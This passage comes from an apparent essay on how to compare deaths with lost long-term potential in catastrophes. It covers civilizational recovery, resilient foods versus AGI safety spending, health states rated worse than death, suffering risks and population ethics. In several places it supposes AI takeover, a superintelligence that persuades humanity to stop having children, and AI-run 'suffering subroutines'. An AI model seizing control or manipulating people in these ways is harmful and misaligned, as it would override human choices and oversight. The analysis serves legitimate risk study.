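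Population recovery does not by itself restore technology. Ord notes that people invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that survivors who lost it would develop it again. The industrial revolution happened only once, and Ord reports that scholars debate whether it would have happened at all if it had not started as it did.

MacAskill is more optimistic. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, he points out that most of the world industrialised within two hundred years of Britain, and infers that farming societies can generally industrialise quickly once the knowledge exists. But these countries could buy British machines, hire British engineers and sell goods to a rich world economy, while survivors of a catastrophe might have only books.

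Survivors would also have fewer natural resources. Bostrom worried that people might be unable to return to our level if earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract. In his book *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell imagines a rebuilt society that mixes old and new technology, such as traditional windmills that generate electricity. His example suggests that survivors needn't repeat the whole history of coal and steam, but it doesn't show that windmills could power an industrial economy.

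The first few years might be the most dangerous. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, cite modelling in which a war between India and Pakistan with about 100 small nuclear weapons would cool the world by roughly 1.5°C. They also cite work in which smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter of about five years. Humans survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, but Denkenberger and colleagues consider it unclear what this implies for modern agriculture.

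*Resilient foods* are foods that people could produce without normal sunlight, such as mushrooms. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a worse situation, in which farming stops everywhere. It concludes that in the worst case, factories might replace farms before stored food ran out, but that this is "by no means guaranteed". Such diets might also leave people badly malnourished. The paper recommends more research, larger food reserves, response plans, and commercial production of resilient foods before any disaster, because a technology already in wide use is easier to expand quickly.

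### Repeated setbacks

Researchers also disagree about what recovery means. The essay on longtermist terminology finds that some writers mean restoring industry, others reaching present-day technology, and others building a space programme that could settle other planets. According to the essay, Luisa Rodriguez's analysis of the path to recovery shifts from reaching present-day technology to restoring industry. The difference matters for long-term potential because a society that restored industry could collapse again, perhaps many times.

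A small model with invented numbers shows how this could turn a probable recovery into serious lasting damage. Suppose a civilization at our level has a 50% chance of becoming permanently secure, a 40% chance of collapsing and a 10% chance of extinction. After a collapse, survivors have a 90% chance of returning to our level, where they face the same odds again. If S is the chance that humanity eventually becomes secure, then

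S = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × S

and S is about 78%. If a collapse happened tomorrow, the chance would fall to 90% of that, or 70%. If all the value of the future depends on becoming secure, the collapse destroys 10% of humanity's potential.

Now suppose each rebuilt civilization has worse odds because it has less fuel, more old weapons or less trust between governments. Each has a 30% chance of becoming secure, a 50% chance of collapsing again and a 20% chance of extinction. The chance of eventually becoming secure is then about 70% today but only 49% after a collapse. In this case, a collapse destroys almost 30% of potential, even though survivors still have a 90% chance of rebuilding each time.

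By the same reasoning, the essay suggests that even the 2008 financial crisis carried some small risk of premature extinction. If so, recoverable and existential catastrophes would differ only in degree. But nobody knows whether second attempts would be more dangerous. Survivors might instead be more careful with the weapons that nearly killed them, in which case a collapse could lower the risk of extinction.

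### Resilient foods compared with AGI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to compare lasting damage with another existential risk. They asked whether money does more long-term good when spent on resilient foods or on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Their institute, ALLFED, works on feeding people after global disasters. In their model, a nuclear winter or abrupt climate change could destroy much of the world's agriculture, and civilization might then collapse and might never recover. Preparation would reduce the damage by keeping more people fed.

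A comparison of this kind multiplies several uncertain quantities:

Potential saved per dollar = chance of the catastrophe × lasting damage if it happens × share of the damage prevented ÷ cost

The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges, much as Jones did for spending on AI risk. One version of the model took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk. In *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) built an earlier version in the online tool Guesstimate. The AGI part of that version came from an existing model of the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety.

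In two comparisons using the survey inputs, the 2022 paper reports about 84% and 98% confidence that resilient foods are more cost-effective. A 2021 draft gave 86% and 99%. Like Jones's percentages, these depend on the chosen ranges. They can't be checked against history, because there is no record of civilizations failing to recover from nuclear winter.

Whether resilient foods or AI safety is the better use of money depends most on how much lasting damage a nuclear war would do. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5% and estimates that about one such war in fifty would destroy humanity's potential, so the average lasting damage from a war is about 2%. If $100 million spent on resilient foods prevented a tenth of that damage, it would save 0.01% of humanity's potential (5% × 2% × 10%). To match that, $100 million spent on AI safety would have to reduce existential risk from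 AI, which Ord puts at 10%, by one part in a thousand. If the lasting damage from a war were only 0.2%, a reduction of one part in ten thousand would be enough.

The same figures give a way to compare deaths with existential risk. If lasting damage is 2%, a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would reduce humanity's long-term potential as much as a rise of two percentage points in extinction risk, or one point for every 2.5 billion deaths. This ratio applies only to this war, because a pandemic with the same death toll might leave cities, farms and the climate unharmed and so do much less lasting damage.

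*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* applies similar methods to disasters that shut down the world's electricity and industry. AGI safety became the better use of the first money only when four inputs were set to pessimistic values at once in one version of the model, and seven in the other. Confidence that the whole programme of about $40 million beats AGI safety is lower, between 50% and 88%.

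The paper nevertheless concludes that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. Both findings can be true because the first money spent in a neglected field can pay for the best projects, even if the larger problem deserves a bigger budget. The comparison therefore depends on how much each field already receives. Spending on AI safety and estimates of AI risk have both changed greatly since 2022, so the 84% figure is a weak guide to where the next dollar should go now.

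### Quality-adjusted civilization years

A simpler proposal adapts the QALY to whole civilizations. *Quality-adjusted civilization years* multiplies how much worse a catastrophe makes global civilization by how long the effect lasts. If Covid-19 made civilization 50% worse for two years, it cost one quality-adjusted civilization year, or QACY. If climate change made it 80% worse for 200 years before things returned to normal, the cost would be 160. (Both percentages are illustrations, and 50% seems very high for Covid-19.)

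The unit works well for temporary disasters. The proposal describes the burden of an existential catastrophe as "near-infinite", which makes extinction hard to compare with a permanent loss of 1%. Getting finite numbers requires choosing a date at which to stop counting, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two disasters. Over 1,000 years, a permanent 1% loss amounts to 10 QACYs, far less than the 160 in the climate example. The two are equal if counting stops at 16,000 years, and over a billion years the permanent loss reaches 10 million QACYs.

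Dividing every burden by the length of the future would remove the infinities. But the result would be close to the fraction of potential lost, and it would depend on the same uncertain estimate of how long humanity will last. The unit also doesn't specify how deaths affect the quality of a civilization, so a world with 1% of today's population but excellent institutions could score anywhere from very well to very badly.

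### Lives saved during a catastrophe

If survivors are important for recovery, saving a life in a catastrophe might do more for the long-term future than saving one in normal times. When only one person in 100 survives, each survivor makes up a hundred times as large a share of humanity as before. On one simple view, the long-run value of saving a life also rises a hundredfold.

Critics accept this for the sake of argument but point out that severe disasters are rare. Let R be the population before the disaster divided by the population after it, and P the chance of a disaster that severe. Preparing to save one life in such a disaster has a long-run value of P × R, compared with 1 for saving a life today. If a disaster would leave 1% of people alive and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, R is 100 and the value is 0.1. If every tenfold increase in R cuts P by more than a factor of ten,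 preparing for the most severe disasters has the least value, and a donor who can save a life for the same price either way should save one today.

One weak point is the assumed rate at which probabilities fall as death tolls rise. No recorded disaster has killed 90% of humanity, so critics have to extrapolate from smaller wars and epidemics. A new weapon or an engineered pathogen could kill in ways past disasters did not, which would make extreme losses more likely than the extrapolation implies. The critics reply that the frequency of the deadliest wars seems to fall even faster than they assume.

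The cost per life saved may also differ. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimate in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally* that preparing resilient foods would cost at most $400 per life saved. The best global health charities spend $100 per year of life, or about $4,000 to save someone with 40 years left. If the $400 estimate is right, preparation is the better choice even when only deaths are counted. But the paper's estimate of expected lives saved ranges from 1 million to 300 million, so the cost per life is very uncertain.

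The formula P × R probably also gives too much long-run value to a life saved in normal times, because humanity's survival doesn't depend on any one of 8.2 billion people. Beckstead expects such a life to matter in the long run mainly through ripple effects, such as slightly faster economic growth. Ord thinks advancing all progress by one year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. At that rate, a person who lives another 40 years would advance progress by about 0.15 seconds, or roughly 5 × 10^-18 of a billion-year future.

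A nuclear war that killed 99% of people and did 2% lasting damage would destroy about 2.5 × 10^-12 of humanity's potential per death. If the war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, preparing to save one of those lives is worth 2.5 × 10^-15 of that potential, about 500 times as much as the small advance in progress. This estimate assumes that each extra survivor makes recovery more likely by the same amount. If 82 million people would be as likely to rebuild as 83 million, saving the extra million would add almost nothing to the chance of recovery.

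## Outcomes worse than extinction

A catastrophe that humanity survives could be worse than extinction if the survivors, or the beings who come after them, had lives so bad that an empty world would be better. Three of the four measures tend to hide this possibility. A death count can't exceed the whole population, 8.2 billion today, and a world of permanent misery might add nothing to it. Existential risk gives extinction and permanent misery the same weight, because both count as existential catastrophes. Estimates of the fraction of potential lost often stop at 1, because it seems odd that humanity could lose more than all of its potential.

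Some versions of welfare-adjusted life years can rate an outcome as worse than extinction. DALY weights stop at a state as bad as death, but QALY weights can be negative. If AI rule kept everyone alive for 40 more years at a weight of −0.5 instead of 1, people now alive would lose 492 billion QALYs, compared with 328 billion from extinction.

The fraction of potential lost can measure these outcomes if it is no longer capped at 1. If extinction scores 0 and the expected future scores +1, extinction is a loss of 1 and a future worth −1 is a loss of 2. Greaves's formula already allows such scores. Removing the cap matters when a government has to choose between a policy with a 10% chance of extinction and another with a 6% chance of a future worth −1. The second policy has the lower existential risk, but its expected loss is 12% of humanity's potential instead of 10%.

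### Health states that people score below death

The best evidence that people rate some lives as worse than being dead comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible states, and the newer one has five, which makes 3,125. Researchers ask members of the public to value a sample of these states on a scale where full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states worse than being dead have negative values. They then estimate the values of the remaining states with a statistical model.

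An ordinary time trade-off can't produce a value below zero, because nobody can live for a negative number of years. In the older British procedure, described in *Time trade-off*, interviewers first ask people whether they would prefer immediate death to a period in the health state. Those who choose death then consider a life with some years in the state and some in full health, and the interviewer varies the mix until that life seems as good as dying now. If it takes nine healthy years to make up for one year in the state, the state's value is −9. Extreme values like this are one reason researchers doubt that the procedures for states better and worse than death produce values on the same scale, according to *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants*.

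*Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes the newer method, in which people compare a shorter healthy life with ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state. Someone who finds five healthy years just as good as those twenty would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state's value is −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, from people who would rather die now than live through all twenty years.

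Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method with 1,200 adults and 102 health states. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted their values in August 2026. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared them with two earlier sets:

| Value set | Lowest value | English adults who score below zero |
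|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels (1997) | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, five levels (2018) | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, five levels (2026) | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The worst state is about twice as far below zero in the new UK set as in the England set. The share of states that count as worse than death also depends on the method. *Valuing health-related quality of life* gives 5.1% for the England set and over a third for the 1997 set. A government review questioned some interviews behind the England set, though its findings remain contested. The percentages of adults also exclude people in care homes and hospitals, because the survey covers only private households.

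The scores are hard to interpret near the bottom of the scale. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* points out that an answer of −1 could mean "−1 or lower", and that some people give zero to several very different states, perhaps because they refuse to call any life worse than death. In *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) report that of 983 Dutch respondents who each valued ten states, 382 rated none worse than dead.

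Earlier studies had found a more serious problem. The average negative value hardly changed as states became more severe, which suggested that the negative values might be noise. Roudijk and colleagues answer that with each increase in severity, more people give values just below zero, and these mild negative values keep the average from falling. When they looked at each person's answers separately, more severe states did get lower values.

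People living in these states often judge them less harshly than healthy people do. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over and found that 1.8% were in states rated below zero, or worse than being dead, on the 1997 UK values. About 45% of that group called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. The group was small (115 people), and the researchers did not ask them to compare their lives with being dead. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely only on healthy people's judgments about which lives are worse than being dead.

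Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, challenge the assumption that QALYs need a zero at death, and the Office of Health Economics calls that choice of zero arbitrary in a summary. Hospitals may be able to do without a value for being dead, but anyone who compares extinction with miserable survival needs one.

### The zero point in life satisfaction

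The same problem affects WELLBYs. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses placing the neutral point, where life has no value for the person living it, at 5 out of 10, the middle of the scale. This fits the idea that someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied has zero wellbeing, but it would count many ordinary lives as bad. If the neutral point were 0, even a life of constant agony could not count as bad.

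In a pilot survey of 128 people for the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, respondents on average put "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3, but said they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and people may want to go on living for the sake of their children or their work even when they aren't satisfied.

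The choice between those two neutral points can change whether takeover or extinction ranks as worse. For the takeover that lowers everyone's satisfaction from 6 to 3, the loss to people now alive is 64% as large as the loss from extinction if the neutral point is 1.3, and more than four times as large if it is 5.3.

### From one life to a whole civilization

Scores like these describe how good a life is for one person, and it takes several more steps to reach a judgement about humanity. EQ-5D respondents imagine ten years of poor health while the rest of the world carries on. Someone who would prefer death to those years need not think that everyone else should die too.

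Adding up the good and bad lives in a civilization requires a moral assumption that the surveys don't test. In a time trade-off, people give up their own healthy years to avoid their own bad ones, but averaging over a population lets one person's good health make up for another's agony. On the new UK scale, the average English adult scores 0.891 and the worst state scores −0.567. If everyone else stayed at the average, about 61% of people would have to be in the worst state before the total fell below zero. Many people would call a society worse than nothing at a much lower percentage, and others would never say so of any society that might recover.

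Whether an outcome is worse than extinction also depends on whether the bad conditions last. A generation of misery followed by a billion good years could be far better than extinction.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks had a column for "hellish" outcomes, one step worse than "terminal", but he placed no concrete outcomes in it. Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilization could end up there, and distinguish three kinds of outcome:

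- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a huge population suffers so badly that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

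They score a mostly happy life as +1, a life that never begins as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. By this count, a future with a quadrillion people, 1% of them in agony, would contain 10 trillion terrible lives and still be worth 98% as much as one in which everybody was happy. It would be a realized s-risk, but not an existential catastrophe at any cut-off Greaves considers. In a 2017 talk, Max Daniel, another researcher in this field, called s-risks the worst existential risks, a description that fits only some of them. The scoring also treats a tortured life the same as a mildly unhappy one, so it understates how much worse a world full of torture would be than a mildly unhappy one.

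Lock-in could turn a bad period into a negative future, but life under a permanent dictatorship might still be worth living. A lock-in worth 0.2 would lose 0.8 of humanity's potential, less than the 1 lost in extinction, while one worth −0.2 would lose 1.2.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks into three groups by cause, a classification associated with the researcher Tobias Baumann. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects, agential ones involve deliberate harm by powerful beings, and natural ones happen without anyone's intervention.

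Sotala and Gloor's main examples of suffering as a side effect involve AI. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour efficiently, so a superintelligence that built vast numbers of worker programs might give them something like pain. If it didn't care about their suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design. Sotala and Gloor call such programs suffering subroutines. An AI might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and delete them, which Bostrom calls mind crime. Sotala and Gloor's examples of deliberate harm include criminals kept alive for endless punishment and civilizations that create suffering to extort others who want to prevent it.

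No data exist on how likely these outcomes are. Sotala and Gloor rely on historical parallels such as the transatlantic slave trade, in which advances in seafaring made it possible to ship nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. They also report an opposing argument, that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will abandon cruel methods when better technology makes them inefficient. Machines have reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might do the same for factory farming. This argument is encouraging only if the more efficient methods are also less cruel.

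### Counting animals and digital minds

Whether the future's total value is positive may depend on which beings count. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012, more than eight for every person alive today. If a year of each person's life is worth +1, an average value of −0.12 for each of those animals' lives would cancel out a year of all human welfare. Nobody knows the true average, though MacAskill's assessment of animals' lives is "fairly pessimistic".

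If farming at that scale continued for as long as humanity did, it could make the expected value of the future negative. Extinction would then be an improvement, and Greaves suggests that people who hold this view could use only the intrinsic value of human lives as their benchmark. They would also have to consider the wild animals that humans leave behind, whose lives might be good or bad.

Digital minds could matter even more because there might be so many of them. A trillion worker programs, each with a life worth −0.01, would have a total value of −10 billion, which would outweigh 8.2 billion people with lives worth +1 each. If there were only a 10% chance that the programs felt anything, their expected value would be −1 billion, and the total including the people would be +7.2 billion. An AI takeover that spared everyone but ran such programs could be better or worse than one that killed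 everyone and ran none. Which is worse depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer, which Sotala and Gloor treat as an open question.

### MacAskill's case for optimism and a reply

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, is much more likely than the worst, anti-eutopia. People sometimes do good things for their own sake, but they "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". Atrocities are usually a means to something else, such as power, or a side effect of pursuing it. People could therefore create a future full of bliss because they wanted it, but hardly anyone would aim for one full of misery.

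MacAskill thinks this gives some reason to expect the future to be good overall, but he accepts that the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. If anti-eutopia were 100 times as bad as eutopia was good, eutopia would have to be more than 100 times as likely for the two together to have a positive expected value.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's claim about motives but deny that it supports his optimism. They argue that most possible futures lie between the extremes, and that a moderately bad one could be the most likely. Their main argument is that harming is easier than helping. A driver could kill or injure a crowd on any ordinary day, but almost nobody gets the chance to save that many people single-handedly. Living bodies and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damage to one can ruin the whole.

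People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they may do great harm to strangers for a small benefit. They make mistakes too, and Persson and Savulescu think accidents with powerful technology are far more likely to produce a hell than a paradise. MacAskill suggests that good values might be locked in, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that concern for distant generations will become a leading ideal worldwide while human nature remains so partial.

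The argument is more convincing about destruction than about lasting misery. Breaking a complex system usually kills the beings that depend on it, which also ends their suffering. Misery lasting millions of years would need working farms, power stations or computers to keep its victims alive. Factory farming is a better example of lasting misery than the car in the crowd, because people carefully maintain it for cheap meat and don't intend the suffering. It shows that a lasting system of misery doesn't require malice, which weakens MacAskill's inference from motives, but not that such systems will outweigh everything good in the future.

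Sotala and Gloor describe another reason for optimism, from Carl Shulman. Advanced civilizations might devote some resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If the two were equally intense, even a slight preference for creating pleasure would make the total positive. But if MacAskill's concession about the worst experiences also held for artificial minds, it would undermine this argument, because a small amount of the worst suffering could cancel a large amount of pleasure.

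### How much suffering should count

The balance also depends on how people weigh suffering against happiness. If H is the total happiness in a future, S is the total suffering and w is the weight on suffering, then

V = H − w × S

Classical utilitarians set w, the weight on suffering, at 1, so a future is as good as extinction when it contains equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight needs five units of happiness to make up for each unit of suffering. By that weighting, some futures that a classical utilitarian would call good are worse than extinction.

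The table applies the formula to an expected future with 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and to an AI takeover with 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Painless extinction is worth 0.

| Weight on suffering | Expected future | AI takeover | Order, best first | Loss from the takeover (extinction = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Expected future, takeover, extinction | 0.9 |
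| 5 | 60 | −70 | Expected future, extinction, takeover | 2.2 |
| 20 | −90 | −370 | Extinction, expected future, takeover | Extinction is no longer a loss |

The takeover is worse than extinction if the weight is above 1.5, and the future that people expect is also worse than extinction if the weight is above 11. Two people who agree on every fact about the takeover could still disagree about whether it is better than extinction, because they use different weights.

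Some suffering-focused views can't be expressed by giving suffering a single weight relative to happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe one on which no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so even one tortured person might give an otherwise happy future negative value. On another view, found in Buddhism and Epicureanism, happiness is only the absence of suffering, so a future can never be better than an empty world. They also include person-affecting views on which creating happy people matters little but creating miserable ones can be very bad.

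To avoid conflict between these views, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce either extinction risk or the risk of astronomical suffering without raising the other. This approach works for some safety research, but not for a policy that makes extinction less likely by making a permanent dictatorship more likely.

Even a classical utilitarian may have reason to fear a takeover more than extinction. If a takeover would probably lead to a modest future worth 0.2, but might lead to one worth −2, it is worse than extinction in expectation when the chance of the bad result is above 1 in 11. If the likely future is worth only 0.01, as it might be if an AI conserved people the way we conserve giant pandas, the threshold falls to about 1 in 200.

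## Arguments that deaths and lost potential share no scale

The comparisons so far have assumed that some number of deaths is as bad as any given loss of potential. Philosophers have four different reasons for doubting this, and people often run them together:

- Lost potential has no weight of its own, so only harm to people counts.
- Deaths and lost potential are incomparable, at least in some cases.
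- One of them has absolute priority over the other.
- Many small claims can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. If lost potential has no weight, there is still an exchange rate between it and deaths, and that rate is zero. The limit on adding up claims is about what people ought to do, so someone who accepts it can still agree that extinction is by far the worse outcome.

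### Whether lost potential matters in itself

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state in which nobody is left. If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, nearly everyone would agree that it got worse as the deaths rose, but they would disagree about how its badness changes at the last death. On an equivalence view, the badness stops rising, because nobody remains to suffer from humanity's absence. On a further-loss view, it jumps, perhaps enormously. Pro-extinctionists think the situation then starts to improve, though most of them would condemn the killing.

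Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong. People freely stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

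On an equivalence view, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as 82 million expected deaths, and a takeover that kills nobody is bad only if it makes people's lives worse. Models of AI policy that count only people now alive work in much the same way. Extinction could still be somewhat worse than its deaths alone, because, Torres argues, people who know nobody will come after them may feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. But only people alive at the time can feel this despair, so the harm can't approach the loss of 10^16 future lives.

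The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that only the last two can make extinction wrong on a contractualist view.

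*What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns, 2015) sets out the non-identity problem, which is the main difficulty for views that count only harm to particular people. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. Any large policy changes who has children and when, so within a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose an AI takeover leaves humanity alive for a million years with lives barely worth living, whereas without it other people would have had wonderful lives. Nobody born long after the takeover is worse off because of it, since without it they would never have existed. Yet most people would say that something had gone badly wrong. Extending these views to cover people who will be born whatever anyone decides helps little, because after a few generations there are hardly any such people.

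Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids the problem, for example by asking whether a principle is justifiable to whoever lives in the future, without knowing who they will be. On this view, a takeover that leads to permanent tyranny wrongs the people who live under it, but painless extinction leaves no future people to wrong. The takeover could therefore be the more serious wrong, even if the people under the tyranny had lives worth living.

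In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue against Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, another philosopher with a similar view, that nothing in either theory prevents possible people from having a claim to be brought into existence. If so, contractualism alone doesn't show that lost potential has no moral weight. But this reply needs a limit, since otherwise every couple who decided against another child would be overriding a possible person's claim.

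Lost potential can still matter even if the welfare of possible people is ignored. Torres lists other things that extinction would end, including art, unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, and the only beings known to act for moral reasons. Günther Anders, a German philosopher of the nuclear age, wrote that the dead would die a "second death" because nobody would remember them. An abstract by Owen Clifton on the Queen's University website gives a reason to look beyond total happiness, since a dystopia could contain more of it than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

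These losses don't grow in proportion to the number of future lives. If humanity needed 1,000 years to complete its theory of the universe, extinction after 2,000 years wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Anyone who values humanity's survival for such reasons gives its potential some weight but can't calculate that weight from the number of future lives.

### Small improvements

Suppose one disaster kills a billion people and humanity recovers completely. Another kills nobody but permanently removes 1% of humanity's potential. Someone considers the two carefully and finds neither worse. It is natural to conclude that they are equally bad, but the small-improvement argument, associated with the philosophers Ronald de Sousa and Ruth Chang, gives a reason to doubt it:

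1. Suppose the two disasters are equally bad.
2. Change the first so that it kills a thousand fewer people, which makes it less bad than before.
3. It must now be less bad than the 1% loss.
4. But sparing a thousand people out of a billion doesn't seem to settle the comparison.
5. So the disasters weren't equally bad to begin with. Since neither was worse, they were incomparable.

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives a more everyday example, adapted from Parfit. One life is turbulent, with great highs and lows, and another is drab, with nothing but Muzak and potatoes. If neither life is better than the other, adding ketchup to the potatoes improves the drab life but doesn't make it better than the turbulent one. Chang calls the relation between such lives parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

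The philosopher John Broome would explain such cases by vagueness. Perhaps no exact number of deaths makes the first disaster worse than the second, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. In borderline cases, "the deaths are worse" would be neither definitely true nor definitely false. Vagueness would then explain why a thousand lives make no clear difference, without a further relation such as parity.

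There might also be an exact answer that nobody knows. A thousand lives is a millionth of the death toll, and nobody can judge the value of 1% of the future that precisely. We could make the improvement larger by having the first disaster kill 900 million people instead of a billion, and many people would probably still be unsure. But they might be unsure because they know very little about the future, and the argument works best when we know everything relevant about both options, as we do with the potatoes.

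If there is an exact but unknown exchange rate between deaths and lost potential, a government can assign probabilities to the possible rates and use the average. That average would need some other justification if the outcomes are incomparable, because there would be no true rate to estimate.

### Critical ranges

In population ethics, incomparability arises mainly from the idea that creating a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, examines views on which this is true of lives within an interval of well-being. Adding such a life is neither an improvement nor exactly neutral, but it isn't necessarily undesirable.

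Thornley explains how such a critical range works. Each person has a welfare score, w, which is positive for a good life and negative for a bad one. For a critical level q, the value of a population X is

v(X) = Σ (w − q)

We repeat the calculation for every critical level in the range, and one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and we compare one person at 5 with three people at 2. At a critical level of 0, the values are 5 and 6, so the three people are better. At 4, the values are 1 and −6, so the one person is better. Neither population's value is at least as high at every level, so the two are incomparable.

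Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". If one person's welfare drops from 20 to 19 and someone is added at 2, the change harms one person and adds a supposedly neutral life, so it ought to be bad. But the value falls from 16 to 13 if the critical level is 4 and rises from 20 to 21 if it is 0, so the change doesn't count as worse on this view. With enough extra people at 2, the original person could end up in misery and the result would still be incomparable with the starting point.

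The number of possible people makes this a serious problem for comparing deaths with lost potential. Suppose a government can either save D people alive today or ensure that N future people exist. Dying costs each person alive today 10 units of welfare. The critical level applies only to the future people, since those alive today exist whatever the government does. The advantage of protecting the future is then

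N × (w − q) − 10 × D

The table shows how many deaths would leave the two options incomparable, again using a critical range from 0 to 4.

| Possible future people | Future welfare of 2 | Future welfare of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Fewer than 1 billion deaths | 3–5 billion deaths |
| 10 billion | Fewer than 2 billion | 6–10 billion |
| 25 billion | Fewer than 5 billion | 15–25 billion |
| 1 trillion | Fewer than 200 billion | 600 billion–1 trillion |

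The range of incomparability widens in proportion to the number of possible people, but a wider range doesn't always make the choice harder. If there would be a trillion future people, each with a welfare of 10, the range starts far above the 8.2 billion people alive today, so protecting the future is definitely better than saving everyone now alive. If their welfare would be 2, neither option is better, however many people alive today would die.

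The verdict can therefore depend on small differences in future welfare. If a trillion future people had a welfare of 4.1, protecting them would be better than saving everyone now alive, but at 3.9 the two options would be incomparable. Nobody can predict the welfare of distant generations that accurately, or say exactly where the range should end.

Thornley reports that several philosophers accept greedy neutrality, but he thinks its consequences are worse than Broome's example suggests. If the neutral range includes lives with a little happiness and no suffering, adding enough of them to a wonderful population stops it from being better than a terrible one. Replacing the range with a single critical level would remove the incomparability, but adding a good life below that level would then make the world worse. If the critical level were 4, enough good lives at level 2 would be worse than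 a population in agony.

Critical ranges also can't explain incomparability between populations of the same size, because subtracting q for each life lowers both totals equally. Any takeover that left the number of people unchanged would therefore count as better than, worse than or equal to no takeover, even if it gave people more pleasure but less freedom and many of us couldn't say whether their lives were better.

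Parfit came to think that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise, with no exact truth about how much of one makes up for the other. Thornley builds his theory on imprecise exchange rates between the good and bad things within lives. For example, a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly may find the deal neither worth taking nor worth refusing, and that may still be true with one pea fewer. Thornley argues that his view avoids the most troubling kinds of greediness. It also explains why two lives of the same length can be incomparable.

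### Absolute priority

Some people would avoid exchange rates by always putting one measure first. A government that put potential first, as it would if it strictly followed Bostrom's maxipok rule, would reduce existential risk as far as possible and consider deaths only to break ties. A government that put lives first would consider potential only when its options had the same expected deaths.

The argument for such a priority is that some losses seem different in kind, so no amount of a lesser loss could equal them. Lexical views in population ethics similarly hold that enough excellent lives are at least as good as any number of mediocre ones. These views are attractive because they avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with wonderful lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

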